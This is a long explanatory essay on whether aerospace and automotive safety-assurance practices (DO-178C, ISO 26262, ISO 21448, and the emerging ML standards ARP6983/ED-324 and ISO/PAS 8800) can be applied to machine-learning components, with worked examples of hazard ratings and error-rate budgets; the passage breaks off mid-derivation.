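# Applying Aerospace and Automotive Assurance to Machine Learning, and What Machine-Learning Teams Need from the Tools

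## Assurance terms and how machine-learning components are built

Assurance is the planned work of gathering evidence to justify confidence that a system meets its requirements. Aircraft makers must do this work before an authority lets a new type carry passengers, and car makers do a version of it for brakes, steering and driver-assistance electronics. Engineers developed the practice for mechanical parts and later extended it to programs that people write line by line. They now also build machine-learning (ML) components. An ML component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from a model trained on data, and it includes the software that runs the model. Engineers have not yet settled how much of the older practice works for these components, or what tools ML teams would need to follow it.

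### The vocabulary

A requirement is a written statement of what a system must do, or must never do, that is precise enough to check. Evidence is a test result, analysis or review record that supports a claim about one exact version of the system, so a test report on last month's build cannot establish with certainty how this month's build behaves.

Verification checks that the system meets its requirements. Validation checks that the requirements themselves are complete and correct. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), expects both. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, illustrates the difference with a fuel-management system. Software requirements may specify exactly how the system should pump fuel around the tanks, and the code may follow them perfectly. But the aircraft needs a balanced load and a steady supply of fuel to the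 engines. If the pumping rules do not provide these, the software passes verification and the aircraft is still unsafe. Rushby attributes most software errors to incorrect requirements, which validation is meant to catch.

Independence means that someone other than the people who built a thing checks it.

Engineers still check simple equipment by testing the finished product. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on showing that aircraft systems are safe, explains that this does not work for complex or highly integrated systems, because engineers either cannot determine all the states the system can enter or cannot run the number of tests needed. The circular instead calls for "development assurance", which is planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The worse a failure would be, the more development assurance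 a project needs.

### One function on its way to approval

Engineers usually draw the process as a V. The left arm runs down from the whole aircraft to lines of code, and each level sets out the requirements of the level above in more detail. The right arm runs back up through tests, each of which checks the product against the requirements at the same level on the left.

Developing software that moves fuel between an aircraft's wing tanks, for example, starts with an analysis of what happens if the function fails. Rushby points out that failure includes malfunction and unintended function, which are often worse than loss of function. A transfer pump that stops is a nuisance, but one that runs when it should not could starve an engine. The systems engineers therefore write two system requirements: keep the wing tanks within 300 kg of each other (the figures in this example are invented),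 and never draw from a tank that has fallen to its engine reserve. Work at this level follows ARP4754, the recommended practice for developing aircraft and their systems. Its current edition, SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), leaves the details of software, electronic hardware and safety assessment to companion documents.

Under DO-178C, the companion standard for airborne software, software engineers turn the system requirements into software requirements. Here, the software must switch the transfer pump on within one second when the measured difference exceeds 250 kg for five seconds, and switch it off if either gauge reading is invalid. The 50 kg between the two figures allows for gauge error and for fuel that moves while the software waits. The engineers then produce a design, with low-level requirements detailed enough to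 program from (such as which module smooths the readings and which one holds the timer), and write the code.

Testing starts at the lowest level and works up. The first tests feed the timer module an imbalance lasting 4.9 seconds and then one lasting 5.1. Testers next check the complete software against the software requirements, using both ordinary inputs (DO-178C calls these normal range test cases) and bad ones, such as a missing or negative gauge reading (robustness test cases). The team then tests on a rig with real pumps, and finally on the aircraft itself, on the ground and in flight. At every level the team maintains traceability, which means recorded links in both directions between requirements, code and tests, so that anyone can find which test covers the five-second rule.

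The V shows how the records relate, and teams need not work through it in order. In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) note that developers can satisfy DO-178C with waterfall, agile or model-based methods, provided they maintain the two-way links between records.

People outside the development team must check some objectives, and more of this independent checking is required when a failure would be more severe. In the United States, "designated engineering representatives" do much of the official oversight. The FAA approves them, but the companies employ them. Rushby concedes that this can look like a conflict of interest, but argues that insiders know their system better than visitors would and that the arrangement makes more people available for the work. The representatives hold reviews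 at set points during development. An FAA guide to these reviews puts the planning review first and the development review second, so the reviewers see the plans well before there is a product to test. The authority approves the fuel software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine.

### Objectives and records in place of a failure rate

The aviation software standard DO-178C sets out objectives, activities that can satisfy them, and descriptions of the evidence that shows they have been satisfied. It does not set a maximum failure rate for developers to measure. An objective might be that the software requirements agree with the system requirements. The activity would then be a review, and the record of that review would be the evidence. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the circular that accepts DO-178C as one way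 to comply with the rules, describes the guidance in these three parts, as does the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

Certification requires considerable paperwork. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's own engineers, names 22 kinds of record in its contents list. Five are plans for certification, development, verification, configuration management (control of versions and changes) and quality assurance. Three are in-house standards for requirements, design and code. The rest include requirements, source code, test cases and results, problem reports, trace data, an index of the exact configuration and a closing summary of what the team accomplished. Applicants submit a minimum set to the certification office and must provide the others on request.

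Failure rates do apply one level up, to aircraft systems. The guideline for a catastrophic failure is a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour. No test programme could measure a rate that low, and developers need to establish it before the aircraft carries passengers. In an illustration that Rushby uses, a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about ten million hours. A billion hours would take a hundred such fleets.

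The aircraft-level targets are failure rates, but the software objectives all concern correctness, and developers meet more of them when failure would be worse. In DO-178B, the 1992 predecessor of DO-178C, 66 objectives applied to software whose failure could be catastrophic and 28 to software at Level D, the lowest level with any objectives. Rushby sees a conundrum in how extra reviews and tests could lower the failure rate. His preferred answer, which he takes from earlier work by Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood, is to treat the evidence as raising the probability that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never suffer a safety failure however long it runs. The probability of a safety failure can then be no greater than the probability that the software is imperfect. DO-178C does not state this argument, and Rushby wrote that the whole question had received "scant attention".

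### The car standards

Road vehicles have their own documents, divided by the cause of harm. ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. For example, a broken radar chip reports an obstacle that is not there, and the car brakes hard on an empty motorway. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs without any fault. Its current edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses "functional insufficiencies", which include an incomplete specification and a sensor or algorithm that is not good enough for the situation. For example, the radar and camera may work perfectly and the software may do exactly what its developers built it to do, but the car still brakes hard because the software mistakes the shadow of a bridge for a lorry. A withdrawn forerunner, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), explicitly left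 faults to ISO 26262 and also covered foreseeable misuse by drivers.

Most concerns about learned components fall under ISO 21448, because a trained detector that misses a pedestrian has usually not malfunctioned. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) concentrates on ML and covers inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in the AI elements of series-production vehicles.

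### How a team builds an ML component

Dmitriev and colleagues list camera-based detection of runway debris among the airborne uses, and it is a fair counterpart to the fuel pump.

The team first collects images of runways, with and without debris, in sun, rain and dusk. People then label the images, typically by drawing a box around each object and naming it. The choice of images and labels determines much of what a conventional project would put into requirements, often without anyone noticing. If the labelling guide doesn't cover whether a wet leaf counts as debris, the annotators decide image by image, and the model will reproduce the mixture of their decisions.

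Next the team splits the data into a training set, a validation set and a test set. Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so if one is in the training set and the next is in the test set, the test partly measures what the model has memorised.

A neural network, the usual kind of model for images, stores its behaviour in weights, which are numbers, often millions of them. The training algorithm runs the network on some training images, measures how far its outputs are from the labels, moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. In symbols, it looks for weights *w* that make the average loss

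(1/*n*) Σ *L*(*f*(*xᵢ*; *w*), *yᵢ*)

small, where *xᵢ* is one of the *n* training images, *yᵢ* its label, *f* the network and *L* the measure of error. No programmer writes a rule for what debris looks like. A person can read the fuel software's five-second timer in the code, but nobody can point to the weights that recognise a loose bolt.

People still make many choices, such as the size of the network, how far each training step moves the weights, and when to stop. The team trains many versions with different choices and keeps the one that scores best on the validation set. That score overstates how well the version will do on new images, because the team picked it for scoring well on the validation images. The test set corrects for this only if the team doesn't use it until the choices are final.

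Aviation engineers use "validation" to mean checking that the requirements are right, while ML engineers use it to mean a step in choosing between models, which may not involve any requirements. So they can agree that validation is complete when they are referring to different activities.

After deployment, the chosen model runs on the aircraft's computer, where it receives camera images and returns estimates. Running the model this way is called inference. Engineers often convert the weights to a less precise number format so that the model runs fast enough, which means the deployed model is not exactly the one they scored. Ordinary code around the model resizes the images and sets the minimum confidence a detection needs to trigger an alert. In the simplest arrangement, the weights stay frozen after deployment. Some systems keep learning in operation, but Dmitriev and colleagues exclude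 them from their analysis because they add complexity.

A team that has frozen a network's weights will eventually add images and retrain it, for example because a new airport has a different surface or pilots report false alarms. Retraining to fix one false alarm can change every weight in the network, whereas a programmer can correct the fuel timer by editing one line.

### The everyday tools and what they record

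ML engineers do much of their exploratory work in notebooks, which are documents that combine code, its results, charts and comments. A notebook is a loose record of what its author tried and saw, because the author can run the pieces of code in any order and a saved chart may come from code that has since changed.

Version control, nearly always with Git, stores each saved change to the code with its author, date and a short message. Datasets and weights tend to be too large for Git, so teams keep them elsewhere. Many teams also have a server that runs automated tests on each change and logs which tests passed for which version. These tests mostly check the code, for instance that the image loader returns images of the right size, because retraining the model on each change would cost too much.

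The fourth tool, the experiment tracker, comes closest to an engineering record. For every training run, it can store the settings, the scores and the resulting weights, and usually the code version. A careful team also records the dataset version, so the tracker holds the model's lineage, meaning the data, code and settings that produced the model.

These four tools handle versions and test results reasonably well when judged against the 22 kinds of record in DO-178C, but they have no obvious place for requirements. A tracker can show that run 412 used a given dataset and scored 94 per cent, but not who decided that 94 per cent was enough or which hazard that threshold addresses.

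EASA has now defined some of the missing structure in what it calls learning assurance, which starts with planning, requirements and architecture before moving to data management, training and verification. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the agency published a general framework for AI in aviation in November 2025 and planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply it to particular aviation domains. Dmitriev and colleagues instead examined what the existing rules already allow. In their scheme, training happens at the system level of the V-model, and the software team receives the finished model as a design to implement. They conclude that this satisfies DO-178C at Level D; higher levels add objectives that an unreadable model cannot meet.

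The right-hand column below describes common habits, which vary widely between teams. A team building driver-assistance software under ISO 26262 will write down far more.

| Stage | Conventional airborne software | ML component in everyday practice |
|---|---|---|
| Before building | Engineers write the five plans and agree the certification plan with the authority | The team picks a target score and a deadline |
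| Intended behaviour | Systems engineers write requirements; software engineers refine them | Annotators label examples, with or without a detailed guide |
| Actual behaviour | Programmers write code from the requirements | Engineers write training code; the algorithm sets the weights |
| Checks | Testers write cases from the requirements and run them at each level | Engineers score the model on held-out data after training |
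| Second opinion | People outside the development team check some objectives; official reviewers come in at set points | A colleague reads the code changes |
| At release | The team files test results, trace data, a configuration index and a closing summary | The team stores the weights, the tracker entry and the code version |
| After release | Engineers analyse each change and repeat the checks it affects | The team retrains on new data and compares scores |

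## Why the practices may transfer, and where the comparison is weak

An ML team that keeps its weights, tracker entries and test scores already has much of the raw material for an engineering record. The case for organising that material as aircraft and car makers do rests on three premises:

1. Aircraft and car makers developed their practices for problems that do not depend on the technology. Failures are rare and costly, many people contribute to the product, it keeps changing, and outsiders have to judge it.
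2. The practices have worked.
3. ML teams have the same problems.

If so, the practices should help ML teams once someone has adapted them. But each premise is only partly true, and the conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption, that the adapted practices keep whatever made the originals work. Nobody can be sure of that because, as Rushby complained, little attention has been given to why extra reviews and tests should lower a failure rate.

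### Problems that do not depend on the technology

The maker of the fuel-transfer software cannot wait for accidents to show whether the software is safe, so it needs evidence before the aircraft enters service. The engineers who chose the 300 kg limit may work for a different company from the programmers, and may have retired by the time somebody edits the code, so they have to write down the limit and its purpose. An FAA reviewer who has never seen the program must be able to work out why it switches the pump off. These reasons would apply equally to a mechanical valve or a neural network.

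Engineers have also extended the practices to a new technology, software, and car makers brought them to a new industry when they derived ISO 26262 from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. These cases show that committees found the ideas usable in new settings, but not that the ideas then prevented accidents. The details had to change, too. When the aviation committee replaced DO-178B with DO-178C, it wrote separate supplements for model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods, all of which are closer to ordinary code than ML is.

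The comparison is weak for systems that change frequently. Airlines often fly the same approved software for years, partly because every change is expensive to approve. Aviation engineers therefore know much more about controlling a change than about making changes every week.

### What the accident record can show

Airline travel is very safe. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, with 244 deaths on board. By its count, accidents of every kind averaged one per 810,000 flights from 2020 to 2024, compared with one per 456,000 from 2011 to 2015. Death tolls vary widely from year to year. The crash of Air India flight 171 in June 2025 killed 241 people on board, almost as many as died on board in all the accidents of 2024.

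The argument holds only if development assurance caused some of this safety, and the totals cannot establish that. Other safeguards improved over the same decades. Accident investigators publish what they find, and makers and airlines then fix the same fault across whole fleets. Crews use simulators to rehearse failures that most of them will never meet in the air. Airliners carry duplicate or triplicate systems, so one faulty computer need not endanger the flight. Authorities can ground a type of aircraft. There is also no comparison group, because no airline flies passengers on aircraft whose software was developed without this assurance. The accident rate for jet airliners had already fallen steeply for some twenty years before the first edition of DO-178 appeared in 1982, and most of those aircraft carried little software.

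The causes of airliner accidents are better evidence of whether the practices work than the accident rate is. Coding errors rarely contribute to fatal crashes, although software is now involved in nearly everything the aircraft does. That would be surprising if the practices were useless, though it is also partly due to backup systems and to pilots who cope when the software malfunctions.

The car industry's record is even harder to read. Drivers cause most crashes, so any effect of ISO 26262 disappears in the totals.

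### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes show what the practices can miss. Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a software function that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. On each flight, MCAS read the nose angle from one of two sensors. In October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way in March 2019, killing 157.

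MCAS met its requirements, but the safety assessment that produced them was wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that Boeing had rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", a category well below catastrophic. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and start to correct it within about three seconds. It had tested pilots in a simulator with the tail moving by itself, but had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause the movement. On the accident flights, that failure also made the control column shake and set off airspeed and altitude warnings, and the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

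In the terms used earlier, verification succeeded but validation failed. Reviewers could have followed every link from requirement to code to test and found nothing wrong. The FAA's review was also weak. A panel of international authorities concluded in 2019 that the agency had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

An ML team could make the same mistake even with complete records. Suppose the team writes a labelling guide that excludes vehicles parked on the hard shoulder, because someone assumed they pose no danger. The annotators follow the guide, the model learns from their labels, and the test set omits the same vehicles, so every score looks good.

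The case also partly supports the practices. Because Boeing had recorded its assumption about pilots, investigators could find it, compare it with what the crews did and question the same assumption in other aircraft. Without that record, they would have had to reconstruct Boeing's reasoning from memory and email. Authorities also grounded the MAX, for about twenty months in the United States, while Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors.

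### How far ML teams have the same problems

Most ML teams do not face rare, catastrophic failures. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) attributes the wide use of AI in entertainment and retail to the fact that failures there are not catastrophic. A shop can release software that recommends shoes, watch the sales and correct bad recommendations, and a full set of assurance records would cost more than the mistakes. The comparison with aerospace and automotive work is much closer for a team whose model controls a car's brakes.

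Even that team has trouble with requirements. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) says that aviation companies want ML for tasks that conventional engineering cannot readily handle, such as seeing in poor visibility. Often nobody can write down the full rule for such a task. EASA (2026), in a paper for aviation directors from Asia and the Pacific, accepts that engineers may be unable to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by passing requirements down from level to level. They also cannot link individual weights to a requirement. This is the most serious difference, because conventional reviews and tests start from the requirements.

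Some learned components do have a precise reference. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a function from Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker and Cofer's employer, that suggests an efficient cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins replaced an algorithm that needed too much computing power with a small neural network. Engineers can, in principle, run the original algorithm on any flight and compare the two answers. The developers of a runway-debris detector have no such algorithm and must rely on what annotators drew. The older practices should therefore transfer more easily to networks that imitate an existing calculation than to perception, where car makers most want ML.

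Perception also exposes the component to an open environment. A fuel gauge returns a number within a known range, and testers can list most of the ways it goes wrong, but a camera on a car may show a mattress in the road or a cyclist carrying a ladder. Engineers therefore declare an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions, such as place, weather, light and speed, in which the system is meant to work. An ODD of dry motorways in daylight excludes snow, but a mattress could still appear in the road. Military Aerospace's *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* adds that high accuracy alone does not satisfy certification, because rare weather, unusual equipment failures or missing sensor data may change how a model performs. The problem is smaller for aircraft than for cars, since airports fence their runways and controllers manage much of the traffic.

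The two fields also work at different speeds. An ML engineer can retrain a small model overnight. Aviation's standards committee for AI began work in 2019, and its first ML standard was still a draft in October 2026.

The comparison is also weak because most ML teams in other industries answer to no outside party that requires this kind of evidence. An aircraft maker that skips the evidence cannot sell its aircraft, because the FAA or EASA will refuse approval. European authorities also approve vehicle types before sale, but in the United States car makers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards, and the government acts afterwards through investigations and recalls. Car makers use ISO 26262 in both places, so the practices can survive without a regulator's veto, but buyers write the standard into supply contracts and courts may ask about it after a crash. If strict regulation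 explains part of aviation's safety record, an ML team that copies the documents without the outside check may be leaving out the more useful part.

Aerospace and automotive practices fit general-purpose models, such as large language models, least well. EASA suggests that authorities first ask what task a system supports, what the limits of its operational domain are and what people should not use it for. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot answer completely, because users choose the tasks after release. A company that builds the model into a single-purpose product can answer these questions for its product. The safety cases that researchers have sketched for the underlying models tend to start from particular dangers, such as help with cyberattacks, rather than from an intended use.

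### Aviation's response: a new layer between old standards

Aviation specialists concluded that existing practices were necessary but insufficient for AI. In 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE, the European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, set up a joint committee. Its gap analysis, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), compared existing standards with how engineers develop AI and outlined what a new standard would need. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee found that existing standards did not address specifications in the form of data, and that gaps in training data could produce unintended behaviour. The committee also worried about how probabilistic outputs would interact with conventional systems, which expect definite ones.

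SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a slide presentation for the FAA, summarizes how ML differs from conventional development in three points. In ML, data takes over much of the role of requirements, people cannot directly understand the model's design, and the low-level design cannot be traced directly to a function.

The draft standard that followed is numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE. Under it, engineers assure each "ML constituent" as a single unit, made up of one or more models and the data processing they need to run. For the debris detector, the constituent would include the code that resizes each image.

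In the process Bezzecchi and colleagues describe, engineers first give the constituent its own requirements and architecture. They then collect and check the data, train the model, and verify the datasets and the trained model against their requirements. These steps form the first V. In the second, engineers implement the model in software or hardware and integrate it into the aircraft, following DO-178C and its hardware counterpart unchanged. Together, the two Vs form a W. Between the two Vs, the team must show that the model keeps its performance when moved to the aircraft's computer. Tests of the separate software and hardware items cannot establish this, so engineers have to assess it after integrating them.

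The committee therefore left the established standards unchanged and added a layer for what they do not cover. This supports the case for transfer, but the draft's scope is narrow. Aviation grades software and hardware by design assurance level (DAL), from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no safety effect. The draft goes no higher than DAL C, so developers may not use it if the hazard analysis calls for A or B. It also covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and only models that stay fixed in service. That rules out unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. The first edition also excludes security and human factors.

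The committee presents these limits as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. The limits also mean that engineers who accept the older practices for the most critical conventional software have not agreed that those practices, even when extended, are good enough for equally critical learned components.

Publication has slipped. SAE's first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE were aiming to publish in June 2026, but the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, later listed ED-324 as a draft due on 31 December 2026. The page also lists a study of what reinforcement learning would require, due in June 2027.

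### Where the two aviation authorities differ

The FAA objects to the draft's dates, but its more basic objection, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, is that the draft focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the model they finally install. The agency wants applicants to write requirements for measurable properties of that model and then show that the installed system meets them. These properties include how closely outputs match the expected ones, how much error to expect in use and with what statistical confidence, how far a small change in the input moves the output, and whether the data covers all valid inputs. The agency also distinguishes the model's behaviour inside its ODD from its behaviour outside it.

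This is a striking position for an authority that accepts DO-178C, whose objectives mostly concern the development process. It suggests that the FAA does not expect good process to provide as much assurance when nobody can read the result. Measurement alone still cannot show that a system meets the one-in-a-billion target, but that probably matters less for the low-criticality functions the FAA wants to start with.

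The FAA has otherwise issued no general rules for ML. Its 2024 roadmap calls for using existing safety processes wherever they are adequate, and for approving "learned" models, which stay fixed, before "learning" models, which change in service. For novel questions, the agency and the applicant use issue papers to settle how a single project will show compliance.

EASA began with general guidance and is turning it into rules. It classifies AI by the role left to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work with a person and may act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from DALs, and even a Level 1 system can dangerously mislead a pilot. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only ML constituents that contain no item at DAL A or B and are trained by supervised learning before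 entering service. A developer also cannot apply less rigour merely because the network is a small part of a larger system.

The rules EASA proposed in November 2025, in NPA 2025-07, respond to the EU's AI Act, and EASA expects them to maintain the current level of safety. They cover Levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they cover both supervised and unsupervised learning, a broader scope than ED-324's. They leave reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems, hybrids and generative AI for later. Comments closed in March 2026. As of September, the agency had not published its responses or the second proposal, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

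The agency's guidance now goes further than its proposed rules. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper on AI, which adds Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit symbols and rules). The consultation ended on 12 August. The document is a draft, so applicants cannot treat it as a settled way to get an autonomous aircraft approved.

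Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) has consulted on a special condition, an extra requirement for technology that the normal rules do not cover. The CAA's *UK special condition trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* acknowledges that the existing rules for small aeroplanes do not deal adequately with machine learning.

### The car industry's response

Car makers already have a published document, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which covers AI in road vehicles and supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Developers using it work from safety requirements for the AI element through data, testing and safety analysis to monitoring on the road, and assemble the results into an argument that the element is safe enough. Its scope has no criticality cut-off like the one at DAL C.

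"PAS" stands for Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can publish with less agreement than a full international standard needs. A PAS lasts three years and can be extended once, by up to three more. ISO must then turn it into another kind of publication or withdraw it. ISO/PAS 8800 was published in December 2024, so ISO must decide by the end of 2027 whether to extend, convert or withdraw it. Car makers can use it now but should expect the text to change.

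### Whether anyone has certified an airborne neural network

By October 2026 no authority appears to have announced a certificate for a neural network in a safety-critical role on a civil aircraft. The Collins altitude function has come close to an easier target, since it is a DAL D function that only advises the pilot. Collins described the network, its ODD, the training data and process, and the test results to the FAA, and the two agreed in an approved issue paper how such evidence could satisfy the rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues regard this as a demonstration that ML can pass through existing processes. The agreement on a method is useful, but the FAA must still approve equipment that uses it.

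Progress at DAL C has been slower. Daedalean, a Swiss company, applied in December 2021 for approval of a camera system that spots other aircraft. Its published plan was to have the system certified in 2023 and upgraded to DAL B for emergency automatic landing in 2024. In October 2024, EASA's AI programme manager said the agency's framework would allow a first Level 1 certification in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). In October 2025, AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, found that no authority had yet certified safety-critical AI for civil aviation.

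Because of these delays, supporters of transfer cannot yet point to a safety-critical network that has gone through the whole process and into service. In a press release, Destinus (2026), the defence company that bought Daedalean in January, calls its technologies "certified" but names no certificate. The delays do not show that the practices fail for ML, since they come largely from one applicant and new avionics often run late for reasons of money or staffing.

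## Setting the required rigour from hazards

Aviation's draft ML standard goes no higher than DAL C, so a team planning an airborne network needs to know early which DAL its function will get. The team cannot choose the level, because it depends on what could happen to people if the function goes wrong. Engineers work that out in a hazard analysis, ideally before anyone designs the component. A hazard is a system condition that can lead to harm, such as a car braking hard on a motorway with nothing in front of it. Car makers use much the same reasoning but a different scale.

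### Aircraft: from failure condition to DAL

Aviation engineers call a hazard a failure condition. They list the aircraft's functions and ask how each could stop or misbehave in each phase of flight, and how that would affect the aircraft, crew and passengers. For fuel transfer, one failure condition is a pump that stops, and another is a pump that drains an engine's tank unnoticed.

Engineers rate each failure condition by its worst credible effect. The rating determines both a tolerable probability and a DAL:

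| Severity | Typical effect | Probability per flight hour, on the order of | DAL | DO-178C objectives for software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 |
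| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 10⁻³ or less | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 |

If the drained tank could stop one of the two engines, engineers might rate the condition hazardous, and the fuel software would have to meet 69 objectives. They would probably rate it catastrophic if it could stop both.

The severities and probabilities come from the FAA's system-safety circular, *AC 25.1309-1B*, which presents the probabilities as guidelines. Applicants need not calculate a probability for minor conditions, and a result within a factor of three of the hazardous or catastrophic figure can still pass. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) points out that the probabilities apply only to hardware in conventional projects. Software is assigned a DAL instead.

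The required rigour depends on the severity rating, which often depends on an assumption about how people will respond. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of a crew error. Applicants must instead show that pilots will recognise a warning and can reasonably be expected to act on it in time. Boeing's "major" rating for MCAS relied on such an assumption.

### Cars: from three scores to an ASIL

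ISO 26262 grades hazards by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the lowest, to D. Hazards below A are rated QM ("quality management"), which means a company's ordinary quality process is enough. A higher ASIL calls for stricter reviews, more thorough tests and assessors with greater independence.

Engineers score the hazard in a particular driving situation on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal), exposure from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability), and controllability from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). The standard gives a lookup table for combining the scores. If no score is zero, adding the three numbers gives the same result as the table: 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower is QM.

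Suppose a car travelling at 120 km/h brakes fully because its computer wrongly reports an obstacle, and the car behind is close. People could die, so severity is S3. Motorway traffic makes up a large part of ordinary driving, so exposure is E4. The driver behind has very little time to react, so controllability is C3. The three ratings add up to 10, which corresponds to ASIL D.

If the brake hardware available to this function could produce only moderate braking, most following drivers could cope, so controllability would become C2 and the hazard would drop to ASIL C. If the vehicle also spent little time in motorway traffic, exposure might fall to E3 and the level to ASIL B. A software check that catches false alarms would not lower the level, because the standard requires engineers to rate the hazard as if the system had no such safeguards. A very reliable computer would not lower it either,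 because exposure measures how often the car is in the situation, not how often it malfunctions.

The scores are less objective than they look. Analysts rating the same motorway scenario have disagreed about whether it was C2 or C3, which at S3 and E4 changes the result from ASIL C to ASIL D. The number of situations to score also grows quickly. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International describes splitting the ODD into representative road segments, each with up to 36 pre-crash scenarios.

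### From the braking hazard to error rates

ASIL D sets how carefully the team must work, but it doesn't limit how often a detector may report an obstacle that isn't there. ISO 21448 covers false alarms from a detector that has no fault, and under it the team sets its own criterion for acceptable risk. Someone then has to turn that criterion into error rates for the network.

The team starts with the operational design domain (ODD), because an error rate means little until people know which roads and weather it covers. In this example, the ODD covers motorways with a central barrier, in daylight, on dry or wet roads without snow, at up to 130 km/h. A human drives, and the system brakes only in emergencies. The figures that follow are invented.

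Suppose the company accepts one rear-end collision from false braking per 100 million hours of driving. If one false braking in ten causes a collision, the car can brake falsely at most once per 10 million hours. The network processes ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour. If one false detection were enough to trigger the brakes, the network could make only one such error in 360 billion images, and nobody could demonstrate an error rate that low.

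The engineers therefore change the design so that the car brakes only if the network reports an obstacle for several images in a row and the radar detects something in the same place. If the radar also falsely detects an obstacle in one in 10,000 of the network's sustained false alarms, the network can be allowed one sustained false alarm per 1,000 hours, which is a workable requirement.

Missed obstacles need a separate calculation. Suppose drivers fail to notice a stationary vehicle once in 10,000 hours, and the company accepts one collision per 10 million hours in which the system misses it too. The system may then miss one in 1,000 of the vehicles that drivers fail to notice. The car brakes only when both sensors agree. This radar check prevents false braking but makes missed obstacles more likely, because the system misses a vehicle if either sensor does. The team might therefore allow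 each sensor to miss one in 2,000.

Both limits have to be in the requirements. A detector that never reports anything would never cause false braking.

### Why average accuracy does not answer the requirement

ML teams often summarise a detector by its accuracy, the share of test images it gets right. Take 10,000 test images, of which 100 show a stationary vehicle in the lane:

| Detector | Vehicles missed, out of 100 | False detections, out of 9,900 | Accuracy |
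|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | 99.6% |
| B | 1 | 99 | 99.0% |

Detector A is more accurate overall, but it misses 40 per cent of the images in which the road is not clear. These misses have little effect on its accuracy because nearly all the images show a clear road.

Separate rates for misses and false detections would be better, but they are still per image, whereas the requirements are per encounter and per hour. If A's 40 missed images all show the same lorry, the car may hit it, but if each comes from a different encounter, the car may brake in time in all 40.

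### A worked derivation for an aircraft

Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, published a method in 2025 for deriving a per-image error rate from a safety objective. The example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A network checks each camera image for the sign, and ordinary code confirms the sign if there have been enough detections.

Pilots are still responsible for seeing the signs themselves, so a failure of the alert is classed as minor, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. An earlier safety assessment of the system used a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. The assessment allotted 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to misses by the network, then halved that on the assumption that an average flight lasts four hours and passes two signs. The ML component may therefore miss a sign in at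 most two of every 10,000 taxi operations.

Putting a network's mistakes into a fault tree breaks with convention, because these trees normally contain random hardware failures and leave out software errors. A frozen network is not random either, since it always gives the same answer to the same image. Pai's justification is that the images arrive with some frequency, so wrong answers do too:

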